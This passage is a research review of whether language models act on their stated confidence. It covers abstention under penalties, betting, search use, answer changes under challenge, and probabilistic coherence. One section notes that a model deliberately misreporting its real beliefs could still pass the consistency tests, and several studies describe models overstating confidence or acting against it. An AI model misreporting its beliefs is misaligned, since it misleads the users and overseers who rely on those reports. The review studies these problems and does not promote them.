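Steering towards low stated confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. The part specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained, so the decision to abstain seems to depend on both stated confidence and token probability.

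This is the most direct evidence that stated confidence and the decision share something beyond token probability. But a direction representing mistaken beliefs about correctness could have the same effect as one representing readiness to commit. The result also comes from a single model. In Gemma 3, the two directions had a similarity of about 0.80, and Kumaran judged that subtracting one from the other would leave too little for a meaningful test.

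### Commitment to whom, and at what cost?

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell when the user simply asked again, even though accuracy hardly changed and wrong answers almost always stayed wrong. If stated confidence measured a general readiness to commit, it should have stayed high while the model stuck to its answer.

Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged to the second answer. On 79 of the 80 questions the model got wrong both times, the probe's reading rose from the first answer to the second. A probe trained on correctness can therefore end up tracking which answers a model keeps. The finding held for Qwen2.5-7B on questions outside the probe's training data. Results from Llama-3-8B partly supported it after Tran cleaned up that model's answers, but it did not hold for four other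 models.

A model can also stick with an answer when asked again, yet withhold it when allowed to abstain. When Tran gave Qwen the option to abstain, Qwen did so on 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice and 62% of those it had got right twice.

Kumaran's experiment measures a mild form of deferral, because the user is fictitious, abstaining carries no penalty, and a wrong answer has no consequences. Stated confidence may predict well whether a model abstains there without predicting how it bets or whether it runs a search. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) finds that models often act against their stated confidence in those two settings.

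## When do models act against the confidence they report?

A stricter test than Kumaran's is to penalise errors and see whether the model becomes more cautious. Wang and colleagues did this in January 2026 with a framework called RiskEval. They included the scoring in the prompt, with a wrong answer losing λ points, and asked the model for its confidence. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with λ as high as 100. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard expert questions).

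With a penalty of λ = 100, a model that followed the scoring would answer only when it was at least 99% sure. The models answered nearly every question at every penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is reasonable because a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right.

### Two failures in one result

Wang and colleagues measure the mismatch in two ways. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model's choice agrees with the threshold λ/(1 + λ), taking its stated confidence at face value. Normalized regret also counts how far the confidence was from the threshold:

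normalized regret = |c − λ/(1 + λ)| if the choice breaks the rule, and 0 if it doesn't

In the award example at λ = 10, the model reported 80% confidence and answered anyway, so its regret was an expected loss of 1.2 points. Dividing this regret by 1 + λ gives 0.109, the distance from 0.80 to the threshold of 0.909. If the model had reported 95% confidence, its regret would have been 0, even if the answer was wrong and lost 10 points.

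Both measures therefore reward a model for overstating its confidence. This matters on HLE, where stated confidence was very badly calibrated. At penalties of 10 or more, policy consistency ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the ten models, and expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. The table shows five of these models. Scores are average points divided by 1 + λ. The "outside rule" gives the model's answer only if its stated confidence reaches the threshold.

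| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Score, own choices | Score, outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.62 | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.49 | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.19 | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.12 | −0.61 | −0.03 |

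Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most consistent of the ten models but had the worst score under the outside rule. It often stated such high confidence in its wrong answers that the rule let them through.

The last two columns help separate failures to act on stated confidence from errors in the confidence itself. The outside rule corrects the failures to act, so any remaining loss comes from the confidence. For Qwen3-Next, the rule recovers 0.42 of the 0.79 lost, and inflated confidence accounts for the other 0.37. For GPT-5-nano, nearly all of the loss comes from answering when its stated confidence was too low to justify an answer.

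Across the ten models, the rule improved the score by between 0.31 and 0.69. But even with the rule, no model scored above 0 on HLE, which is what it would get by always abstaining. The gains came from making the models abstain, and there is little sign that the rule picked out good answers.

GPQA gives clearer evidence that models fail to act on their confidence, because some models were fairly well calibrated on it. GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.09, but at high penalties its choices agreed with the threshold only 16% of the time. Applying the outside rule raised its score from −0.18 to just above 0.

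On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano scored slightly higher by ignoring its stated confidence than it would have under an outside rule based on that confidence. Its stated confidence averaged 81%, but its answers were correct much more often. A model that acts against its stated confidence may be using a better signal.

### Wording or stakes?

The RiskEval prompt included the words "Provide your best answer", which a model could take as an instruction to answer rather than abstain. Wang and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to use its confidence to decide and to abstain if it was not confident enough, but abstention hardly changed. However, the new prompt still included the request for a best answer. Kumaran and colleagues had to reword their prompt before Gemma 3 27B abstained reliably.

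*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of wording from the effect of the stakes. The main experiment gave short factual questions to twelve versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a threshold t. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored 0, and abstaining scored t.

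At a threshold of t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, though the rule requires more abstention at a higher threshold.

Some models already abstained on about nine questions in ten, which left their rates little room to rise. Four others abstained on 38% to 66% of questions under the same wording, and the higher threshold still raised their rates by at most 3.4 points. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model accounts for how serious an error would be.

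Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the models averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained only the probability and the rule, without a question.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found a larger contrast of this kind in six older models. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions, but they refused 93% to 99% of the time when the researchers turned the same choice into a pure gamble.

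Splitting the task across separate prompts helped. In one arrangement, the model had one prompt for answering, one for estimating its confidence, and one for deciding. With a penalty of 8, this raised the average GPQA score from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single prompt barely helped (−3.43). The models could apparently do the arithmetic, but often didn't apply it when they also had to answer a question.

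Some larger models do respond to stakes. GPT-4o and the others in the four-phase study abstained more as the instructed threshold rose. Moon reports the same of four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues, who devised this scoring rule. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by always abstaining.

### Letting an outside rule decide

If a model doesn't apply a threshold, a program can apply one for it. Moon tested this using P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is true, rescaled using questions with known answers. The program returned the model's answer only when the rescaled P(True) exceeded a threshold t. It answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, whereas the models on their own had not become more cautious as the threshold rose.

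The rule's usefulness depended on the rescaling. At t = 0.5, it scored 0.067 points per question more than the "I abstain" prompt, but at t = 0.75 there was no clear difference. When Moon fitted the rescaling on TriviaQA trivia questions and applied it to those in PopQA, the rule scored worse than always abstaining at t = 0.75. An outside rule ensures that the threshold affects the decision, but it can't correct for confidence that is badly calibrated on new questions.

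*MIRROR* (2026) tests a coarser rule that labels whole subject areas as strong or weak based on a model's past results. In weak areas, models with some knowledge of their own weaknesses still failed to act on it in 56.2% of cases. Showing them their scores was not enough to fix this, but an outside router that used the scores cut these failures by 76%.

Across 16 models, the router eliminated failures in weak areas, while a confidence threshold that escalated the same number of tasks left a failure rate of 31.7%. The router escalated 48.4% of tasks on average. This comparison favours the router because handing over every task in a weak area removes the model's failures there by definition.

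### The Behavioral Alignment Score

In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) use the outside rule to grade stated confidence. Their Behavioral Alignment Score uses the same scoring as RiskEval, but averages over every threshold t from 0 to 1 instead of choosing one penalty. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) at threshold t.

An answer with stated confidence s passes every threshold up to s, so adding up the points over that range gives its score:

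- right answer: s
- wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

A right answer stated at 0.95 confidence scores 0.95. A wrong one scores −0.19 if stated at 0.50, −0.81 at 0.80, and −2.05 at 0.95. If the stated confidence is s and the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest when s = p, so the score is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

The score reflects confident errors that ECE largely misses. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (0.68 and 0.69), but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral scored −1.26. More of Llama's wrong answers had a stated confidence close to 1. All twelve models in the study scored below 0 on these questions, so users would have done better, on average, by rejecting every answer than by following the models' stated confidence.

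Asking Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each raised its score to −0.25. Rescaling its original confidence scores against an answer key raised the score to 0.02. Llama would have scored the same by stating 19.4%, the share of its answers that were right, as its confidence in every answer (0.194 + 0.806 × ln(0.806) ≈ 0.02). The rescaling removed the overconfidence, but the rescaled confidence scores were of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

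One wrong answer stated with near certainty can dominate the result, as *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) notes in applying the score to AI agents. A wrong answer stated at 0.9999 scores −8.2, which cancels more than eight right answers stated at 0.95. Yet the score gives little weight to high-stakes decisions, because penalties of 10 or more correspond to thresholds above 0.909, only about 9% of the range. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues allow for other weightings.

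The Behavioral Alignment Score measures what someone would gain by following the model's stated confidence, not how the model itself behaves. A model could score well and still answer every question regardless of the penalty for wrong answers, so the score needs to be read alongside a measure of the model's own choices, such as policy consistency.

### Betting against a forecast

Models can act on their confidence by betting as well as by abstaining. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to bet on 366 open forecasting questions from the prediction site Metaculus. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models. The paper was revised in 2026 as *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*.

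The researchers first asked for a forecast, reading it both from the number the model stated and from its token probabilities. In a separate prompt, they showed the model the market's probability and gave it $100 to bet. In one condition the model had to maximise its expected winnings, which means betting everything on the side with favourable odds. In the other it had to maximise the expected logarithm of its money. If the model's probability p is above the market's probability m, the best bet on "Yes" is then this share of its money:

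(p − m) / (1 − m)

The models often bet against their own forecasts. Their bets agreed in direction with their forecasts at most 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts more often than not. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the optimum than a bet of zero would have been.

One objection is that the two prompts gave the model different information. The market's probability summarises the views of many forecasters, and a rational agent might revise its forecast on seeing it. Suppose a model forecasts 30% and then learns that the market is at 45%. If it keeps its original forecast, it should bet $33 on "No" under the logarithmic goal. If it averages the two probabilities, its estimate rises to 37.5% and its best bet falls to $17.

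Learning from the market can therefore explain small bets, but it can't easily explain bets on the wrong side. An estimate that moves part of the way towards the market's probability stays on the same side of it. A model that fully adopted the market's probability would have no reason to prefer either side, and since the prompt required a bet, it might choose at random. That would produce about 50% agreement, but the GPT models did worse than that.

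Pal and colleagues also tried to discourage the models from deferring to the market. The prompt described the market as "inefficient" and told the model to form its own estimate before comparing it with the market's. These instructions help, but the market's figure came earlier in the same prompt, so it could still have influenced the estimate. Asking the models for their forecasts again with the market's figure visible would show how much their forecasts had changed.

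A control experiment tested whether the models could work out a bet at all. The researchers replaced the forecast with a fair coin toss and set the market's probability of heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, and every model except Gemma chose the right side. An inability to do the calculation therefore doesn't explain the stronger models' wrong bets on real forecasts.

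The coin toss doesn't test whether models learn from the market, because the odds of a fair coin are already known. The prompts also gave different examples. The published coin-toss prompt gave an example of a bet on each side, while the forecasting prompt gave only an example of betting on "Yes", with a probability ten points above the market's. If this nudged models towards "Yes" even when their forecast was below the market's, they would bet the wrong way, which could push agreement below 50% without any deep conflict between belief and action. Adding an example of a "No" bet to the forecasting prompt would be an easy way to check this.

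### Searching and standing firm

In the revised version of the study, Pal and colleagues gave models 400 trivia questions and a search tool. The prompt promised that searches would return reliably correct answers and told the model to search only if it was unsure. Models did not reliably search when their confidence was low. Since "unsure" has no exact threshold, the researchers scored only whether models searched more often as their confidence fell, so that searching often or rarely overall would not by itself lower a model's score.

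In a third experiment, the researchers challenged the model's answers with replies such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect." A consistent model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and how often the model kept its answer. A correlation of 1 means that the model kept its answers more often in each successively more confident group.

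When confidence was measured from token probabilities in a true-or-false check of the answer, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.04. Llama scored −0.89 on SimpleQA, meaning it was more likely to abandon answers in which it seemed more confident.

But Llama's result depended on how the researchers measured confidence. When they used agreement among 100 sampled answers instead, its score on the same dataset was +0.64, and Mistral's score on GPQA rose from −0.47 to +0.76. Each model's behaviour was therefore consistent with one measure of its confidence but not the other. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that poor confidence measures may explain some of the inconsistency they found. The experiment also didn't use stated confidence, so it is only indirect evidence about whether models act on the confidence they report.

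Acting consistently with reported confidence is also different from judging well when to back down. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent than GPT-4o but better at dropping its mistakes. Averaged over the four datasets, Gemini kept 61% of its right answers and 27% of its wrong ones, while GPT-4o kept 77% and 60%.

Good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17 in the revised study, and in the original betting experiment it ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the goal and the measure of confidence. These figures are very uncertain. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate link.

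### When evidence changes the choice but not the number

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested twelve models on questions that nobody can answer reliably. Each model played an analyst whose client wanted to know whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The model could give a probability, search the web for current information, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment.

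The models committed 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of technical indicators. Their stated probabilities moved much less, from an average of 4.7 points away from 50% with only the question to 7.7 points with the full panel.

A second experiment replaced the numbers in the panel with false ones. The models committed 24.5% of the time with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data, and 36.8% with a full panel of entirely false figures. The short panel, which the paper sometimes describes as no panel, contained a price, a recent change and two indicators. Aggarwal concludes that the panel's professional look, not its information, makes models commit.

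That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The false figures were real values for the same asset from an earlier date, adjusted to be consistent with each other, so the models could not tell that they were false. A model that read every indicator carefully and believed the false ones would also commit equally often with real and false panels. In the first experiment, commitment fell to 3.5% when the panel was for a different company, which suggests that the models paid some attention to the panel's contents.

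The average also combines very different results from individual models. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect of the fuller panels. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, committed 4.2% of the time with the short panel and 62.5% with the full one. Three models nearly always committed in this experiment and four never did, although one of those four mostly gave unreadable replies.

It is also debatable whether these models were acting against their confidence. The prompt gave no rewards or penalties, so there was no threshold for them to violate, and telling a client that the chance is 53% can be an honest answer. If we count only probabilities at least 15 points from 50%, the commitment rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. The average stated probabilities are also hard to compare, because the prompt asked for a probability only when the model chose to answer. The two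 averages therefore apparently come from different sets of answers, about 30 for the bare question and 260 for the full panel.

Better evidence comes from a version in which the models first had to judge whether anyone could know the answer. With the full panel, they labelled the question inherently unpredictable 90% of the time, and then committed on fewer than 1% of those questions. This instruction lowered commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough lowered it only to 47.6%. The models could evidently recognise an unpredictable question, and mostly acted on that judgement once the prompt made them state it. The instruction may also have hinted that declining was the expected response.

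## Can a single degree of belief explain both reports and decisions?

A model's decision depends on its threshold for acting as well as its belief, so one mismatch between its report and its decision can't show that it lacks a stable belief. Several studies therefore collect many reports and decisions and test whether a single degree of belief could have produced them all.

### Two tests that leave preferences open

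*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether a model's choices could come from an agent that really holds the probabilities the model reports. The agent may have any preferences, as long as they depend only on its action and the true state of the world. It may also be imperfect. Its probabilities of taking each action, q(a), maximise

Σ q(a) U(a) − C(q)

where U(a) is the expected value of action a given the agent's belief, and C is a convex penalty that can make the agent spread its choices over several actions. One version of C gives the softmax function, so that better actions are more likely but not certain. Any such agent must meet two conditions.

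Sufficiency means that once we know the reported belief, the action reveals nothing more about the true state. If p is the reported probability of illness, a is the action, and θ is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, then

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, and diagnoses illness in 40 of the 100. If 12 of those 40 and 18 of the other 60 are ill, the rate is 30% in both groups and sufficiency holds. If 24 of the 40 and only 6 of the 60 are ill, sufficiency fails, because the model's diagnoses contain information that its reports leave out. Sufficiency doesn't require the reported 30% to be accurate. It would also hold if half the patients in each group were ill.

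Monotonicity means that as the reported probability of illness rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that suit an ill patient. Let d(a) be how much more action a is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. For any two reported probabilities p < p′,

Σ q(a | p) d(a) ≤ Σ q(a | p′) d(a)

and the left side must be strictly smaller if the mix of choices differs. For example, let d be 0 for saying "well", 0.5 for deferring and 1 for saying "ill". At a reported 20%, a model says "well" to 70% of patients, defers on 20% and says "ill" to 10%, which gives a sum of 0.20. At a reported 60%, the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, and the sum rises to 0.65. If the mix at 90% went back to what it was at 20%, no values of d could make the sum rise at both steps. The researchers don't know the model's preferences, so they search for any values of d that would make the sum rise throughout.

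A model that passes both tests behaves like some near-rational agent that holds the reported beliefs, but it could still be deliberately misreporting its real ones. Suppose a model always reports half its real degree of belief. Each report still corresponds to a single degree of belief, and higher reports still correspond to higher degrees, so the model passes both tests. If it acts whenever it is really at least 50% sure, an observer who takes its reports at face value would see it act whenever it reports at least 25%, and would conclude that it considers a missed illness three times as bad as a false alarm. Because the tests don't assume particular preferences, they can't be used to distinguish a false report from an unusual preference.

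### Results on medical diagnosis

The researchers applied these tests to GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four diagnostic tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and persistent crying in children, with 200 cases each. The models gave their probability and their diagnosis in separate conversations, so they couldn't adjust one to match the other.

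All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict test of sufficiency, and rescaling the reported probabilities to fit the outcomes didn't change this. To measure how much information the reports left out, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the true diagnosis from the reported probability, then gave it the model's choice as well. Adding the choice reduced the classifier's squared error by an average of 15.2% for Llama, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek and 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

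So the gaps are small for the stronger models on average, but they depend heavily on the task. On heart disease, the reduction ranged from 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning to 22.4% for DeepSeek. Elsewhere it was often negligible, and only eight of the 16 combinations showed a reduction clearly above zero. For DeepSeek on crying, the strict test detected a dependence, but adding the choice made the predictions slightly worse. Some of the 16 failures may therefore matter little in practice.

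Random variation in the reports could also cause some failures, through the problem with imperfect measures that Westfall and Yarkoni described. If a model's belief is 40% but its reports vary from 30% to 50% between conversations, it could fail the sufficiency test without withholding anything.

The results for monotonicity were better. Nine of the 16 combinations showed strict monotonicity, six were consistent with a weaker version in which the sum can stay level but never falls, and one, Llama on fever, violated even the weaker version. The reported probabilities usually moved with the choices, even though they didn't reflect everything that influenced those choices.

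### One hidden number for 16 answers

Smolin and Wilder allow for noise by treating every answer as an imperfect reading of one hidden number. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease
- whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is a werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average outcome.

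Each case had 16 answers, collected from separate prompts. Three were reports of how likely the event was, given as a number, a phrase or a range. The other 13 were decisions. One had no stated rule, four had a probability threshold, four had a statement of how many times worse one kind of error was than the other, and four had betting odds.

The hidden number for a case, z, lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief in the event. The log-odds of a probability x are ln(x / (1 − x)), and each kind of decision j has its own line:

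log-odds of acting = α(j) + β(j) × log-odds of z, with β(j) above 0

The average stated probability is set equal to the belief z, which fixes the scale. A model's threshold is the belief at which it is equally likely to act or not, where the log-odds of z are −α/β. With α = 2.2 and β = 1, the threshold is 10%, and a model with a belief of 20% acts 69% of the time. Raising α to 11 and β to 5 leaves the threshold unchanged, but the model then acts 98% of the time at a belief of 20%. Stronger models had steeper curves, closer to a strict cutoff at the threshold.

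Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They measured success by concordance, a generalisation of AUROC that measures the share of pairs of cases the predictions put in the right order. The most capable models reached 0.80 to 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Giving each case a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions.

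For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of this predictive performance, measured above chance. For example, if the other 15 answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. Asking a strong model for a probability is therefore nearly as good as inferring its belief from many questions.

Predicting decisions from z doesn't show that the model applied the threshold in its instructions, because the fitted curve can have any threshold. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones, which were 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%, each expressed in three equivalent ways. Of the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructions and Gemma 3 4B was furthest away. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the same decision was framed as a bet. These models'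 decisions still tracked a shared hidden number, but the models didn't consistently convert it into the probabilities named in the prompt.

For the most capable models, decisions added little information about the true outcome once z was known. The average violation of sufficiency was below 5% of the event's overall frequency. This result is compatible with the 16 failures on medical diagnosis because Smolin and Wilder inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decisions themselves, while the earlier test used only the reported number.

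The hidden number could be something simpler than a belief, such as a rough impression of how ill a patient looks, which would also predict many of the answers. The match between GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds and its instructions makes this less likely, because it implies that the model uses the number roughly as a probability. All three domains concern facts, so the results don't show whether a model has an equally stable belief about what a person wants.

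The belief also depends on the model's reasoning in each run. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A report and a decision from separate runs may therefore disagree if the reasoning in each run led the model to a different belief.

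*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found a similar link between beliefs and choices in experiment planning. When reasoning models searched for good reaction conditions, their stated beliefs correlated well with the conditions they chose to test.

### Reasonable decisions from overconfident beliefs

If a model acts on its beliefs, overconfidence will lead it into mistakes even when its decisions are sensible given those beliefs. To test this, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 Python problems, without attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell the problems they would solve from the others better than chance.

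The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts, choosing the problems so that the model could solve half of them. The model could decline a contract, but if it accepted, a correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Before each decision, the model saw its earlier contracts and their results. It then estimated its chance of success and gave its decision in the same reply.

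Even after nine contracts, every model predicted a success rate above 50%. Some nevertheless learned to be more selective. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from accepting most contracts to accepting about half, and its profits rose. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed close to zero.

To check whether the decisions were reasonable given these beliefs, Barkan and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold that separated accepted contracts from declined ones. They fitted a separate threshold t(w) for each level of winnings w, and these thresholds correctly classified nearly all the decisions. They then worked out how much each model valued money. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so the value u of the model's winnings satisfies

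t(w) u(w + 1) + (1 − t(w)) u(w − 1) = u(w)

If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 for a model that has won nothing so far, a threshold of 70% gives u(−1) = −2.33, so losing a dollar matters more than twice as much as winning one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made approximately rational decisions but did badly because they were overconfident.

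The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. They count it as a sign of rationality that every model's value for money rose with its winnings, but the equation guarantees this. It can be rearranged as

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − t(w)) / t(w)] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

so each extra dollar has positive value for any threshold between 0 and 1. The high share of correctly classified decisions is better evidence, but the thresholds were fitted to the same decisions they classified. A model that accepts almost every contract is also easy to classify with a very low threshold.

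The models had instructions to maximise profit, which means accepting a contract whenever the chance of success is above 50%, but also to decline contracts they weren't confident about, so a higher threshold isn't clearly a mistake. Risk aversion could explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour, but another possibility is that its failures affected its decisions more than they affected its stated confidence. In that case, its stated confidence didn't reflect everything it had learned.

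In a third experiment, ten models worked through multi-step software tasks and updated their confidence after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. A model whose decisions closely follow its confidence would therefore become more willing to continue, whether or not the work was going well.

### Probabilities that don't add up

An agent can act on its beliefs even if they break the rules of probability. The usual test for such violations is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of someone who assigns 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative. That person should be willing to pay $0.60 and $0.50 for tickets that each pay $1 if their outcome occurs. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the person spends $1.10 to get back $1.

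In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence as the largest profit per dollar staked that someone betting against a model could guarantee. They gave 15 models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability of 14 overlapping events, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either of the two. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. A bettor could use this gap to guarantee a profit of 1.1 cents by splitting a dollar equally among three bets.

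The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy differed far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model but not the most capable, since the 15 models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, which may explain some of the differences.

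Irrelevant remarks in the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Mentioning a gut feeling of "around 70%" had one of the largest effects, and even a remark about having had coffee that morning had some effect. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared.

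Beliefs should also change coherently when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence under it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' updates depart from this rule. Some ways of presenting the evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to make the models use learned rules of thumb. These rules of thumb often performed better than exact Bayesian calculation.

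A model's direct judgement can be more accurate than a probability calculated from its other estimates if those estimates are wrong. Suppose a model gives an illness a prior probability of 10%, and estimates that a test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability of illness to 25%. Asked directly, the model gives 40%, which is inconsistent with its other estimates. But if the test is really positive for only 15% of healthy patients, 40% is correct. The model's direct judgement may reflect experience with similar cases that its stated rates don't.

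Reasoning and access to code reduce these errors when the correct probabilities are known. Filbry and colleagues used invented proteins, so that models couldn't rely on memory, and calculated the right answer for each set of measurements. Models without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the posterior exactly in the simpler problems and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. With access to code, they could also approximate answers that had no exact formula.

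### How incoherent probabilities can guide action

A decision usually depends only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to "the patient is ill" and 0.40 to "the patient is not ill". The second answer implies a 0.60 probability of illness. If treatment is worthwhile above 0.20, both answers lead to treatment. If the threshold is 0.65, only the first does, so the decision depends on how the question is phrased.

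Andrews and Sarkar's measure also indicates how much incoherence could affect decisions. The guaranteed profit equals the largest change any one probability needs when the whole set is made coherent by spreading the changes as evenly as possible. This averages about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, which would rarely change a decision, and about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, which often could.

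*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports cases where incoherence would clearly affect decisions. The researchers asked models whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Their sum was off by an average of 0.064 for Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average error was 0.122 when the model stated the probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers read them from its first token. In the first-token readings, Qwen answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. A program that acted on these answers would reach opposite conclusions depending on which question it asked.

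Coherence and consistent action can also vary independently. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* checked whether a model's overall probability that a patient was ill equalled the weighted average of its probabilities for different values of a further attribute. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical predictor, and the models that did well on sufficiency and monotonicity did not necessarily do well on this test. Conversely, coherent probabilities can be a bad basis for action, as when a forecaster is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

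### Why the studies disagree

These results look much more favourable than those from RiskEval, where models ignored penalties, or from Pal and colleagues' experiment, where models bet against their own forecasts. Model strength explains some of the difference. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on 200 cases from 20 datasets. They asked for a probability before mentioning any payoffs, then presented the same evidence with the penalty for each error and asked for a probability and a decision together.

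Asking a model for its risk estimate again when it makes a decision separates two mistakes that can lead to the same choice. In one case, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile when the risk of dropout is above 9.1%. Suppose a model first estimates the risk at 20% but later offers no support. If its estimate is now 5%, its belief has shifted, but if it is still 20%, the model has misapplied the costs.

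Small models made both mistakes. When they answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. With reasoning, the rate fell to between 5% and 8% for the best three models, but stayed between 15% and 50% for the others. Adding payoffs also shifted the models' stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation when they answered without reasoning. Smolin and Wilder's prompts all asked for reasoning first, which probably helped their models too.

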